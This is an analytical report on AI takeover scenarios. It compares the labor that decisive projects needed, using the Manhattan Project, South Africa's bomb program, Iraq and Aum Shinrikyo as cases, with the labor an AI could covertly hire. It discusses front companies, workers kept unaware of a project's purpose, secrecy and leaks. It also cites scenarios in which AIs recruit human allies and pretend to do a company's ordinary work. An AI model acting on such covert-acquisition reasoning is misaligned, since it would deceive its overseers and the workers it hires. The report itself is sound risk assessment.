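# The labor behind strategically decisive projects, compared with the labor an AI could covertly buy

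## What is compared and how labor is counted

Some accounts of AI takeover, in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take control of the world from people, depend on a claim about labor. An AI has no hands, and most things that confer power, such as weapons and factories, take physical labor to make. One view is that an AI could hire people to do this work. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a blog post on how AI systems might win a conflict with humanity, describes AIs recruiting human allies who rent servers and buy property for them. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI risk, suggests that the helpers might number only a couple of laboratory assistants. The opposing view is that projects able to shift power between states or companies need more workers than anyone could hire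 unnoticed. Both views are partly claims about quantities, so counting can test them.

This report compares the labor required for decisive projects with the labor an AI could commission. A project is decisive if completing it would give its owner an advantage that rivals could not soon undo, or bring the owner much closer to one. Labor required is the human work a project takes from its start to a working result. Commissionable labor is the human work an AI could pay for and direct, given its money, its means of hiring and how much attention it can tolerate. Whichever of these three runs out first sets the limit, so an AI that can pay 10,000 workers but reach only 50 can commission the work of only 50.

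The gap between the two quantities is

gap = log10(labor required / commissionable labor)

At a gap of 0, the AI could buy as much labor as the project takes. At 1, the project takes ten times as much labor as the AI could buy, and at 3, a thousand times as much. Below 0, the AI could buy more than the project takes. A logarithmic scale suits evidence this rough. If each of the two estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the errors could combine to at most a factor of four, which moves the gap by 0.6. An error that size would still leave a gap of 3 large, but it could turn a gap of 0.3 (a factor of two) negative.

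Both quantities must be measured in the same unit and over the same period. The basic unit is the person-hour, one person working for one hour. A person-year is one person working for a year, taken here as 2,000 hours unless a source gives its own figure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the same convention for injury rates, where 200,000 hours represent 100 employees working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A crew on 60-hour weeks would work 3,000 hours per person in that year, so the convention can undercount a crash project's labor by a third, which is a small error when comparing quantities by factors of ten.

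### Heads, hires and hours

Figures for the size of a workforce often measure different things. Peak headcount is the largest number of people employed at one time. Cumulative hires are everyone taken on over the life of the project, including those who left and their replacements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) makes the same distinction, counting employment as the people on the payroll in one pay period and hires as all additions to the payroll during a month.

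An invented factory shows how far the measures diverge. It employs 200 people for six months, then 1,000 for twelve months, then 400 for the last six. Peak headcount is 1,000. The labor comes to 200 × 6 + 1,000 × 12 + 400 × 6 = 15,600 person-months, which is 1,300 person-years or 2.6 million person-hours. Cumulative hires depend on how many people leave early and need replacing. For a workforce that rises once to its peak and then declines,

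cumulative hires ≈ peak headcount + monthly turnover × person-months

In July 2026, 3.9% of American construction workers left their jobs, according to preliminary figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rounded to 4% a month, that rate means the invented factory replaces 624 people and hires 1,624 in all. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, gives a much higher monthly average of 20% for wartime construction at Hanford. At that rate, the factory hires 4,120 people.

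Now let 260 people build the same factory over five years. The labor is still 1,300 person-years, but the other figures change:

| | Built in two years | Built in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Person-years | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Peak headcount | 1,000 | 260 |
| Cumulative hires at 4% monthly turnover | 1,624 | 884 |
| Cumulative hires at 20% monthly turnover | 4,120 | 3,380 |

A slower schedule cuts peak headcount almost fourfold. It reduces the number of people who ever work on the project by much less, because the number of replacements depends on total person-months, which stay the same. With high turnover, the number who ever work there falls by less than a fifth.

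The trade-off between the number of workers and the years of work is familiar in construction. The construction analyst Zarenski estimates that $1 billion of rebuilding after storm damage takes 4,000 to 5,000 workers for one year, or 1,000 for four to five years. Published job figures don't always show which is meant. IMPLAN, which sells software for economic impact studies, counts two six-month jobs as one twelve-month job, so a "job" in such a study is an annual average and need not be a person. The Bureau's employment figures assign contractors and agency staff to the firm that formally employs them, not to the place where they work, so the payroll of a project's owner can leave out most of the people on the site.

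Person-years are the natural measure for comparing a project's labor with what an AI could covertly buy, since they are roughly what wages buy. Peak headcount and cumulative hires matter for secrecy. A larger peak workforce is easier for outsiders to notice, through signs such as housing, traffic and a crowd at the gate, and everyone ever hired can talk, even someone who left after a month. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program to build the atomic bomb, had 125,310 people at its peak but about 610,000 hires in total, nearly five times as many, by Wellerstein's account.

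### Direct and embodied labor

Direct labor is the work of a project's own staff and contractors, such as the crew that pours a foundation. Embodied labor is the work that went into the machines, materials and services the project buys. For the foundation's concrete, this includes the work of quarry workers, cement makers and truck drivers.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* estimates how many supplier jobs support every 100 direct jobs in an American industry: 88 for construction, 93 for semiconductors and other electronic components, 114 for ship and boat building, and 289 for durable manufacturing as a whole. These figures include the work of replacing buildings and equipment that wear out in production. The Institute also estimates the jobs that exist because workers spend their wages in shops and restaurants. Those jobs do not count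 as labor required, because building a factory does not depend on them.

If a project had to find all this supplier labor itself, in these proportions, the gap would widen by 0.27 for construction and by 0.59 for durable manufacturing. Even in motor vehicles, with 936 supplier jobs per 100 direct ones, it would widen by about 1. The ratios are only a guide. They describe industries in ordinary operation, and the Institute derived them from a series of tables, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*. The Bureau took down the current edition in February 2026 because of a possible error.

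A larger problem is that the ratios depend on a willing seller. A project can buy embodied labor when several suppliers offer the product to anyone who pays, in the amount needed, and the order looks like other orders. Cement, trucks and ordinary computers usually meet these conditions in modest quantities. The purchase becomes difficult or impossible when only a few firms make the product and choose their customers, when a government licenses the sale, or when the product does not exist yet. Quantity can also be an obstacle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the technology journalist Lee, Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, observes that AI companies already strain the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of their chips.

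When nobody will sell a project what it needs, embodied labor becomes direct labor, and usually far more of it. For example, if a firm of 5,000 people makes 50 specialized machines a year, each machine contains about 100 person-years of the firm's work. A project that cannot buy one needs much more labor than that, because it first has to reproduce much of what those 5,000 people know and the plant they use. With only one customer, it cannot spread that work over many customers as the firm does.

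### Skill and calendar time

Total hours hide differences between workers. Suppose a project needs a million hours of general labor and a thousand hours from specialists in a rare craft, and an AI can commission two million general hours but only ten specialist hours. In total, the AI appears to have about twice the hours it needs, a gap of about −0.3. But it has only a hundredth of the specialist hours it needs, a gap of 2, so it can't complete the project. The comparison therefore has to be made separately for each essential kind of work, and the largest gap determines whether the AI can commission enough labor.

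An AI might supply some of the skill itself, doing design, planning and paperwork without any human hours, which would lower the labor required. If half of a past project's labor was desk work of that sort, the gap shrinks by 0.3 orders of magnitude; if nine-tenths was, it shrinks by 1. Cotra describes a further step, in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and the AI tells them what to do. Lee accepts that this could work in principle, but he thinks keeping a whole AI-run society going this way would take tens of millions of people, not a thousand. A single project is far smaller than a society, but one of his reasons still applies: labor has to be in the right place, so a job at a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine.

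Their sharper disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the know-how of skilled workers that isn't in textbooks. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and manuals behind. He thinks the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the plants, because particular people know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra answers that developers have a commercial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Both views are forecasts, and no experiment has settled the question. Specialist hours from a past project may therefore overstate what an AI would have to buy, but setting them to zero would require evidence about the craft in question.

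Calendar time, the months or years from start to working result, needs a comparison of its own because tasks depend on one another. Walls wait for foundations, and machines wait for walls. A project can finish no sooner than its longest chain of dependent tasks allows, whatever its workforce:

calendar time ≥ the larger of (longest chain of tasks) and (person-years / average headcount)

Suppose the invented factory's longest chain of steps that must be done in order takes 15 months. Dividing the factory's 1,300 person-years of labor among 5,000 workers gives a little over three months, but the factory would still take 15. Extra people can even slow the work, because experienced workers have to stop and train them. Some steps in the chain also aren't labor. Lee gives the example of Waymo, a self-driving car company whose technology basically works but which still needs years to expand, because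 building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

The other side of this comparison is the time the AI has before its owners replace it, a rival reaches the goal first, or outsiders who can act against the project discover it (exposure, for short). The AI can use money to add workers much more easily than to gain time.

### Hidden existence and hidden purpose

Covert work can hide its existence, so that nobody outside knows it is going on, or its purpose, so that anyone can see the work but not what it is for. American official usage has a similar distinction. DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, a guide for the US Congress, explains that a clandestine operation conceals the activity, whereas a covert operation conceals who is behind it. Hiding a sponsor is not quite the same as hiding a purpose, but a front company can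 use a plausible business to hide both who is buying and why.

A project that has to hide its existence can't easily use a large workforce, because outsiders might notice it. If the project only has to hide its purpose, it can employ a great many people, provided that each task has an innocent explanation and few people see how the tasks fit together. Most of them are then unwitting workers, who do paid work without knowing its real purpose or their real employer. The Manhattan Project drew on this kind of ignorance. The Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight* on its recruits notes that only project officials and top scientists knew what the project was for. An AI would usually also have to hide that the employer is an AI.

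### The choice of cases

The comparison uses several projects because no single one covers the whole range. The Manhattan Project is near the upper end, and it had the backing of a state at war and unusually full personnel records. The secret weapons programs of South Africa, Iraq and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, which had no government behind it, are included to test how small a workforce can be. The Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA had built under the pretense of deep-sea mining, and Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, are examples of work done under a cover story. Evidence on recruiters who hire strangers remotely is used to assess the supply of labor. The sample is skewed toward projects that left records, since a secret project that nobody discovered has no headcount to cite.

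The comparison also includes a gigawatt data center and a leading-edge chip fab, the plant that makes advanced processors, though neither is decisive by itself. An AI might want them in order to run more copies of itself, and their labor is easier to count because companies build them openly. Several companies own large data centers, and owning one does not put a company beyond the reach of its rivals. A fab's chips still need power, buildings and a use. In the scenario from Cold Takes, AIs use servers and factories as a base for recruiting people, doing research and making military equipment, and they gain power through that later work. An AI may not need to build such a base. The same post describes AIs that keep using a company's existing servers while pretending to do its ordinary work, which could take very little hired labor.

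## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs and the plants that made the material for them. In August 1942, the US Army activated the Manhattan District, the engineering organization that ran the project. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945. Most employees worked at two sites, the Clinton Engineer Works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the Hanford Engineer Works in Washington State. A much smaller group designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

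### Turnover and the headcounts

Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein read a total of about 610,000 hires off a graph in the District's records, but that total includes hires through the end of 1946. He subtracts the people hired after the war and estimates that about 485,000 people worked on the project up to August 1945, or roughly one American in 250.

Turnover accounts for most of the difference between 125,310 and 485,000. Construction crews at Oak Ridge lost an average of 17% of their workers a month from February through April 1944, and those at Hanford lost 20% a month from April through June, according to the personnel volume of the Manhattan District's official history. Both rates come from the busiest period of construction. Plant operators left less often. Tennessee Eastman, which ran one of the Oak Ridge plants, had a turnover of 6.6% a month in early 1945.

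Only 2% of the construction workers who resigned at Hanford complained about wages, while 26% cited their own illness. The Manhattan District blamed dust for a quarter of those illnesses. The contractor dismissed one worker for every three who resigned, usually for repeatedly failing to turn up.

The number of hires probably overstates the number of people hired. Exit interviewers sent some departing workers to other contractors on the same site, where a clerk could count them again as new hires.

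### Person-months and person-hours

The District's monthly employment table begins in April 1944. Its figures for the 17 months through August 1945 total 1,871,814 person-months, with 905,107 in construction and 966,707 in operation and research.

The earlier months appear only as a curve on a graph, so they need an estimate. The simplest one is a straight line from zero in November 1942, when site preparation began at Oak Ridge, to the 121,639 people employed in April 1944. Employment in the 16 months between then averages half the April figure:

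16 × 121,639 / 2 ≈ 973,000 person-months

Hanford's builders worked 58 hours a week until August 1943, then briefly 48, and 54 from September. To convert months of work to hours, the calculation below uses a 54-hour week for construction and assumes a 48-hour week for operation and research. At 4.33 weeks per month, that is 234 hours a month for construction and 208 for operation and research.

| | Construction | Operation and research | Total |
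|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 to March 1944, estimated person-months | 702,000 | 271,000 | 973,000 |
| April 1944 to August 1945, recorded person-months | 905,000 | 967,000 | 1,872,000 |
| All person-months | 1,607,000 | 1,238,000 | 2,845,000 |
| Hours per month, assumed | 234 | 208 | |
| Person-hours | 376 million | 258 million | 634 million |

These are scheduled hours, so they include shifts that people missed. The Manhattan District's history of its safety program (1947) gives an official count of the hours employees worked in the 30 months to June 1945, which cover most of the period. The count is probably 547,883,796 hours. The digitized text has 847,883,796, probably because the first digit was misread, since that total would mean an average week of more than 70 hours. For the same 30 months, the method in the table gives 594 million hours. If the corrected figure is right, the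 official count is 8% lower, which is about what one would expect because it leaves out both missed shifts and Los Alamos.

A round figure of 600 million person-hours therefore seems fair. That is 300,000 person-years of 2,000 hours each. The count in calendar years is lower, about 237,000 (2,845,000 person-months), because people on these wartime schedules worked about 2,500 hours a year.

The safety history also puts the cost of the safety program at $2.8 million, or $1.00 per employee per month. That implies 2.8 million person-months up to June 1945, compared with 2.66 million in the reconstruction. This check does not depend on the doubtful digit.

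The weakest step in this estimate is the assumption that the workforce grew in a straight line before April 1944, which can be checked against spending. Stan Norris, a reader of Wellerstein's article, posted a table of the project's monthly expenditures from *The New World*, a history by Hewlett and Anderson. Between April 1944 and August 1945, the project spent $1,208 million, or about $645 per person-month. Before April 1944 it spent $531 million, excluding $15 million that went to another agency. At the same rate, that would be 823,000 person-months, 15% fewer than the straight line gives. Using the lower figure would reduce the total by only 5%. The test is rough because spending per worker may have changed as the project moved from building plants to running them, but even a 50% error in the early months would change the total by less than a fifth.

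The turnover rates can also be checked against Wellerstein's estimate of 485,000 hires. If construction lost 18% of its workers a month and operation and research lost 6.6%, the project needed about 371,000 replacements. Adding the peak workforce of 125,310 gives 496,000 hires by August 1945, close to his estimate. Wellerstein used a single rate of 17% for the entire project. Applying that rate to the person-months above would give about 609,000 hires by August 1945. That is too many, because by then at least half the workforce was operating plants and doing research, where people stayed longer.

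These figures exclude the labor of suppliers who sold goods to the project at a fixed price. Part of the $1.75 billion that the project had spent by the end of August 1945 paid for work in their factories. The 300,000 person-years are mostly direct labor, so the full requirement was higher.

### Builders, operators and scientists

Construction took about 59% of the hours. Strike records give a separate estimate of construction hours, because the District reported the time lost to strikes both in hours and as a share of potential working time. Hanford's builders lost 14,699 hours, or 0.012%, which implies about 122 million hours of construction work. The same calculation for Oak Ridge gives about 230 million. The two sites total about 350 million hours up to the end of 1946, compared with the 376 million that the reconstruction assigns to all construction by August 1945.

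Some of this work went into building and managing two towns, Oak Ridge and Richland, with housing for about 90,000 people. A project whose workers could live at home in an existing city would not have needed these towns. The total describes this particular project, and later programs managed with far fewer people.

Operation and research took the other 41% of the hours. The District's table combines the two, so the exact share for research is unclear. Many more people ran the plants at Oak Ridge than at Hanford. Laboratories in Chicago, New York and Berkeley did research, as did Los Alamos.

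Los Alamos was tiny by comparison. Wellerstein reads the employment graph as showing a couple of thousand people there at most. The safety history gives about 5% of direct employment at the end of 1944, which would be roughly 5,400 people. Soldiers probably explain much of the difference, because the graph counts contractors' employees and Los Alamos relied heavily on the Army. More than 2,200 officers and enlisted personnel worked there by November 1945.

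Even if Los Alamos had accounted for 5% of the project's workforce throughout, it would have used only about 15,000 of the 300,000 person-years. An AI that replaced the human designers and did everything else at Los Alamos, including the physical experiments, would then have reduced the labor required by a twentieth, or 0.02 orders of magnitude. If no one had been needed for operation or research at any site, the project would still have needed its builders, and the reduction would have been 0.23 orders of magnitude. Almost all of the project's labor went into building large plants and then running them.

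### Scarce skills and how the project got them

The District recruited when nearly every American employer was short of workers. In 1943, Oak Ridge ran so short of ordinary laborers that construction risked falling behind schedule. The government's War Manpower Commission, which controlled civilian hiring, arranged for employment offices in six southern states to send applicants to the project's recruiters before offering them any other job. The government later applied similar priorities nationally, and by mid-1944 the District had first priority for workers.

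Skilled tradesmen were harder to find. At one point the project needed 2,500 more electricians for Hanford and Oak Ridge, and ordinary recruitment had failed. The Under Secretary of War, the president of the electricians' union and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, agreed on a plan to borrow electricians from their employers for 90 days at a time. When the project needed 190 machinists and toolmakers, the District sent out teams of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent. The Commission had authorized its regional directors to release such workers over the objections of their employers, who had urgent war contracts of their own. The teams took a month to find the people they needed.

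The Manhattan District recruited scientists in several ways. It signed contracts with universities, which brought in their existing research staff. Large firms transferred their own specialists. The chemical company DuPont moved technical staff to Hanford and Oak Ridge, and Tennessee Eastman drew on the Kodak plants in Rochester. The District admits that it often paid scientists more than it thought justified because the project could not succeed without them. It also searched the armed forces, and by the time of the first bombing it had individually selected more than 3,500 soldiers with scientific or technical training. The Navy lent up to about 145 engineers and scientists, most of them to work at Tennessee Eastman's plant until the company could find civilians.

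Keeping workers was as important as finding them. When DuPont cut Hanford's construction week from 58 hours to 48 in August 1943, against Groves's advice, turnover among steamfitters and electricians rose sharply. Groves then ordered a 54-hour week. Longer hours meant more pay, so fewer workers left and more applied.

High pay, university contracts and paid recruiters would be available to any rich buyer, including an AI. Other methods required a government. A worker who quit while the project still needed him could be refused a certificate of availability, and without one he could not formally take another job for 60 days. The District could also ask draft boards to leave essential workers in their jobs. A private employer in peacetime has no equivalent powers and would have to rely more on pay.

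### The calendar

The project went from almost no workforce to 125,310 people in 22 months. The straight-line estimate is a net gain of about 7,000 workers a month, but the project had to hire far more because so many left. Hanford alone hired more than 9,000 people in the month to December 20, 1943. Spending rose even faster, from $2 million in January 1943 to $68 million that November.

Construction employment peaked at about 90,000 in April 1944. As crews finished buildings, some workers took jobs operating them, and by November 1944 operation and research employed more people than construction. Employment in operation and research peaked at 68,928 in May 1945. By August, when the United States used the bombs, total employment had fallen to 88,393, about 30% below its peak.

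The project's workforce peaked 14 months before the bombings. Adding builders in the spring of 1945 would have done little to bring the bombings forward, because the plants were already running and the remaining delay depended on how quickly they could produce fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium at the core of the bombs. Wellerstein (2025) explains in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* that this output determined when the bombings could take place. Crews had to build the plants first, and the plants then had to run long enough to produce the material for a bomb.

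The Manhattan Project took three years and had nearly unlimited priority for labor. A covert buyer could in principle spread the same 300,000 person-years over 30 years, with an average workforce of 10,000. But a plant needs operators every day it runs, and the buyer would have to keep the secret ten times as long.

### What the workers knew

Most workers were not told the project's purpose when they interviewed for their jobs. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, remembered asking what he would be working on and being told only that it was secret. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* collects his account with several others. James Forde, who cleaned glassware in a laboratory at Columbia University, learned what he had been working on from a newspaper headline about the bombing. Even some scientists accepted jobs before they knew the details.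 The chemist Glenn Seaborg told recruits that the work was more important than the discovery of electricity and that he would explain when they arrived.

The workers did not know the project's purpose, but they knew they had secret government war jobs, which helped with recruitment. Some came for the wages, while others had lost relatives at Pearl Harbor or wanted to help win the war. According to the official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), the grounds for protecting information were largely patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. A front company can offer the same wages, but it would have to invent a cause to get the same loyalty.

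Because the work was secret, the District could not run an ordinary publicity campaign telling workers why their jobs mattered, and it listed this among the causes of high turnover. Higher turnover also meant more new people to check.

Checking workers' backgrounds was a large undertaking. Wellerstein reports that the authorities rejected a great many applicants for Hanford and Oak Ridge. By 1942 the FBI, which handled background checks for the whole military, was receiving 110,000 name-check requests a month. By 1944 it had 23 million record cards and 10 million sets of fingerprints. Screening continued after hiring. At Tennessee Eastman in early 1945, security was the reason for 21% of dismissals among men and 6% among women.

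Secrecy also depended on powers over workers that went well beyond hiring. District representatives attended union meetings and, with permission, read some union correspondence. The National Labor Relations Board, which normally held public hearings on labor disputes, agreed to suspend action on union petitions at the secret sites. Draft boards granted deferments without the detailed explanations they usually required. When soldiers left the project for other units, the Army tracked them until they died or left the service, and it kept those who had seen sensitive material away from places where an enemy might capture them.

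Even so, routine paperwork could expose the project. In October 1944, the District discovered that monthly Army personnel rosters listed its soldiers' occupational codes, which indicated what kind of work it was doing. It moved the records to an office that specialized in secret units. The sites were too large to hide, so the District focused on keeping their purpose secret.

### Leaks and spies

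The secrecy was far from complete. The Federation of American Scientists reports more than 1,500 investigations into leaks of classified information, a number from the security volume of the official history. That is about one for every 300 to 400 people hired, depending on whether the count of hires stops in August 1945 or at the end of 1946. The ratio measures only what the security staff found and pursued. Some leaks surely went unnoticed, and those investigated did not necessarily involve damaging disclosures.

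The most serious leaks were to the Soviet Union. Spies passed it about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to the essay *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. The two most important spies were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered his help. Both men acted mainly out of political conviction. Fuchs later accepted money, but claimed he did so to prove his loyalty.

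Keeping the workforce ignorant gave little protection against people like these, because physicists designing a bomb had to know that it was a bomb. A shortage of talent made the problem worse. According to the essay, the project could not be choosy about whom it recruited, several agencies divided the work of catching spies, and the project's leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight at home than about preventing espionage. British and American investigators identified Fuchs only in 1949, after decrypting Soviet messages, and he confessed several months later.

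None of this stopped the project. The people who learned the most were agents of a wartime ally that wanted its own bomb and could not shut down the American plants. The American government, which could have stopped the work, was paying for it. An AI buying labor covertly would be in a much weaker position, since a single report to the police or a regulator could end the project. The Manhattan Project therefore shows that a government can hide the purpose of work by hundreds of thousands of people for about three years, but it is poor evidence that anyone hiding from a government could do the same.

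On August 11, 1945, days after the bombings, the government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, partly because it expected disclosures from journalists and tens of thousands of former employees. The report let officials define what people could and could not discuss.

### The Soviet project

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Wellerstein mentions estimates that its project used about 600,000 people in total, but he gives no source, and it is unclear what they count. If they count everyone who ever worked on the project, the Soviet workforce was about a quarter larger than his American estimate of 485,000. If they count people employed at one time, the Soviet workforce was nearly five times the American peak. Converting the figure into person-years would require knowing how long people stayed, and Soviet workers were probably less free to quit.

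The comparison is still somewhat useful because the Soviet project started with information that the Americans had lacked. Soviet scientists had stolen designs and the Smyth Report, and they knew that a bomb would work. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying most likely saved time, although the Soviet Union could have built a bomb within a few years without it. Even with this information, the country had to build the plants and find people to run them, and if the figure of 600,000 is even roughly right, that took an industrial effort on the American scale.

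## Small secret weapons programs: South Africa, Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs with a weapons staff of a few hundred people at most. The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference because South Africa's excludes the people who produced the fissile material.

South Africa's program began in 1971, when the minister of mines approved research into nuclear explosives for civil uses such as mining. The Atomic Energy Board, a state research body, did the early work. Accounts differ on when the aim became military. President F. W. de Klerk later gave the date as 1974, while Stumpf (1995), who ran the Board's successor, the Atomic Energy Corporation, puts the official change at about 1977. Armscor, the state arms company, took over building the weapons around 1980. De Klerk halted the program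 in 1989 and told parliament about it in March 1993, after Armscor had dismantled the bombs.

### The weapons staff

The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) puts the program's workforce at about 70 in the early 1980s and 230 in 1989. About half of the 230 worked directly on weapons. David Albright's 1994 history for the Institute for Science and International Security gives higher figures of 100 and 300. Of the 100 in the early 1980s, only 40 worked directly on weapons and 20 built them. The rest worked in administration and security.

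The Pretoria study also estimates average staffing, at 70 people from 1971 to 1980 and 150 from 1980 to 1989. That gives

70 × 9 + 150 × 9 = 1,980 person-years

If the staff instead grew steadily from 100 to 300 during the 1980s, as Albright's figures suggest, the total is about 2,400 person-years. The Manhattan Project took 300,000, or 120 to 150 times as many.

Few people had to know about South Africa's nuclear weapons program. About 400 people worked directly on it between 1970 and 1993, less than twice the number employed in 1989. Based on average staffing, and including the years of dismantling and conversion after 1989, the program took roughly 2,800 person-years, or about seven years per person. The same calculation gives about six months per person for the Manhattan Project.

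The work was slow. The Board had its first complete device in November 1979, eight years after the program began. Armscor did not finish a weapon that met its own standards until August 1987.

### Design and production

South Africa's designers had built a device by mid-1977 but had no fissile material to put in it. The country's pilot enrichment plant did not produce enough for one device until the second half of 1979. By then an accident had stopped the plant, and according to Stumpf it delivered no more weapons material until July 1981. From the end of 1982, Armscor completed less than one device a year, which matched the plant's output, so more designers could not have raised that rate. Armscor's strict safety and reliability requirements also delayed it by several years.

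The labor used in production is harder to count. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a privately run website, puts the pilot plant's staff at 250, but it is unclear where the number comes from. The plant's first stages began working at the end of 1974 and it closed in February 1990, so 250 people would have supplied about 3,750 person-years. That excludes construction, which began in 1971. The table below assumes that construction took no more labor than the 15 years of operation.

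| Work | Average staff | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and first devices | 70 | 1971–1980 | 630 |
| Building weapons | 150 to 200 | 1980–1989 | 1,350 to 1,800 |
| Running the enrichment plant | 250 | 1975–1990 | 3,750 |
| Building the enrichment plant | unknown | 1971–1977 | up to 3,750 (assumed) |
| Total | | | about 6,000 to 10,000 |

If the figure of 250 is too high or too low by a factor of two, the range widens to about 4,000 to 17,000 person-years. South Africa therefore used between a hundredth and a tenth of the Manhattan Project's labor. Some of the plant's labor shouldn't count toward the bombs, because the plant also made fuel for civilian reactors.

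Spending provides a rough check on the labor estimate for the enrichment plant. Stumpf puts the total cost of the program at less than 680 million rand, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate, over ten years. Albright reports that the weapons operation cost about 10 million rand a year in the early 1980s and 20 to 25 million at the end, plus 36 million for new and improved buildings. That adds up to roughly 180 million rand, which leaves 500 million. Stumpf does not break down his total, but most of the rest most likely went to the enrichment plant. At the weapons operation's running cost per worker, 500 million rand would pay for about 4,600 to 6,200 person-years, which falls within the table's range of 3,750 to 7,500 for building and running the plant. The check is loose because of inflation and the plant's equipment costs.

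Design was thus a small part of the total, and most of the labor went into production, as in the Manhattan Project. Suppose an AI could replace everyone who worked directly on the weapons, including the people who physically made them. If they made up half of the weapons staff throughout, it would save about 1,000 person-years. This would reduce a requirement of 6,000 person-years to 5,000 and narrow the gap by 0.08 orders of magnitude.

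### What South Africa already had

Even 10,000 person-years understates what a newcomer would need, because South Africa built its bombs on top of an existing nuclear industry. *South Africa's nuclear weapons programme* (Enger 2008) treats the country as an example of what a state can do secretly with few resources, but notes that, unlike most other states, it was one of the world's largest uranium producers and did not have to import its raw material. South Africa had also spent years sending students abroad to learn nuclear physics and engineering, and the United States had sold it a research reactor and trained South African staff.

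The program did not have to recruit its first team, either. The Board's reactor division dated from 1961 and had lost its main project, a new type of power reactor, in 1969. In 1971, the Board reorganized the division to work on explosives. Its nine groups covered fields from theoretical physics to metallurgy and electronics. In 1980, a few of its key people moved to Armscor, which could fill the other posts with its own staff. Armscor had 26,248 employees in 1989, about 1% of whom worked on nuclear weapons.

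*The South African nuclear fuel industry* (Auf der Heyde, 1993) lists annual state grants to the country's nuclear bodies that add up to about 5.1 billion rand from the 1971/72 financial year to 1989/90, more than seven times Stumpf's figure for the weapons program. The 1987/88 grant alone, about 706 million rand, was larger than the program's entire cost. At the weapons operation's running cost per worker, 5.1 billion rand would represent some 50,000 to 60,000 person-years. That is far too much to attribute to six bombs, since the grants also paid for large civilian fuel plants and interest on loans. But a buyer with no nuclear industry would have to reproduce some of this wider industry, and so would need more than the 6,000 to 10,000 person-years in the table.

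South Africa could buy only some of what it lacked. In the mid-1970s, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor it had sold to South Africa. South Africa had already paid for one consignment and did not get its money back until 1981. The pilot plant later made the replacement fuel. South African buyers imported machine tools, furnaces and other equipment through secret purchasing networks in Europe and the United States. Most of these goods were not under international nuclear export controls, though importing them broke the sanctions against apartheid. When the buyers could not get a part abroad, the plant's own staff had to develop one, so the program had to supply directly the labor that a purchased part would have embodied.

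### Iraq's larger program

Iraq's nuclear weapons program was larger than South Africa's, but it had not produced a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Stumpf calls the Iraqi program vast, with huge financial and human resources, and says that South Africa's program appears to have cost a fraction of the reported Iraqi cost. He gives no headcount or budget for Iraq, so his comparison cannot be converted into person-years.

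Stumpf argues that expense need not limit the spread of nuclear weapons, provided the country is reasonably advanced industrially and its technical goals are modest. He cites South Africa as proof, though Iraq might suggest the opposite. Albright notes that South Africa's technical abilities made it less dependent on imports than Iraq or Pakistan.

South Africa's total is closer to a minimum than to a realistic budget for an AI planning a similar project. South Africa ran the cheapest program that succeeded, and other programs spent more and failed, so a covert buyer could not count on succeeding for the same amount.

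### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious group that tried to make chemical and biological weapons. On March 20, 1995, its members released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program failed. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive one uncovered outside a government and concludes that the group persisted despite repeated failures. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* attributes much of what outsiders now know to interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Those interviews were the basis of a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study's second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and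 colleagues, 2012), examines the group's difficulties in making biological and chemical weapons.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy who led the study, explained at its launch part of the difference between Aum's chemical and biological results. He said that biological work takes a practical feel learned in the laboratory, whereas a properly trained person can do the chemical work by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum could buy equipment and premises but not that practical feel, and years of persistence did not make up for the lack of it.

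This is some evidence for Lee's side of the argument about tacit knowledge, since the group lacked a skill it couldn't get from books. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Aum had no AI of the kind Cotra has in mind to guide its people. Danzig's remark also supports the opposite side in the case of chemical weapons, where ordinary training was apparently enough to kill people, though far fewer than the group had hoped.

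Aum's labor can only be estimated within a range. Bleek dates the biological program to the 1990s, so it had at most about five years before the subway attack. If we assume that the weapons work as a whole occupied 50 to 200 people full time for those five years, it took 250 to 1,000 person-years. That range spans a factor of four, and the true uncertainty could well be larger. To match even the lower South African total in five years, Aum would have needed 1,200 people working full time.

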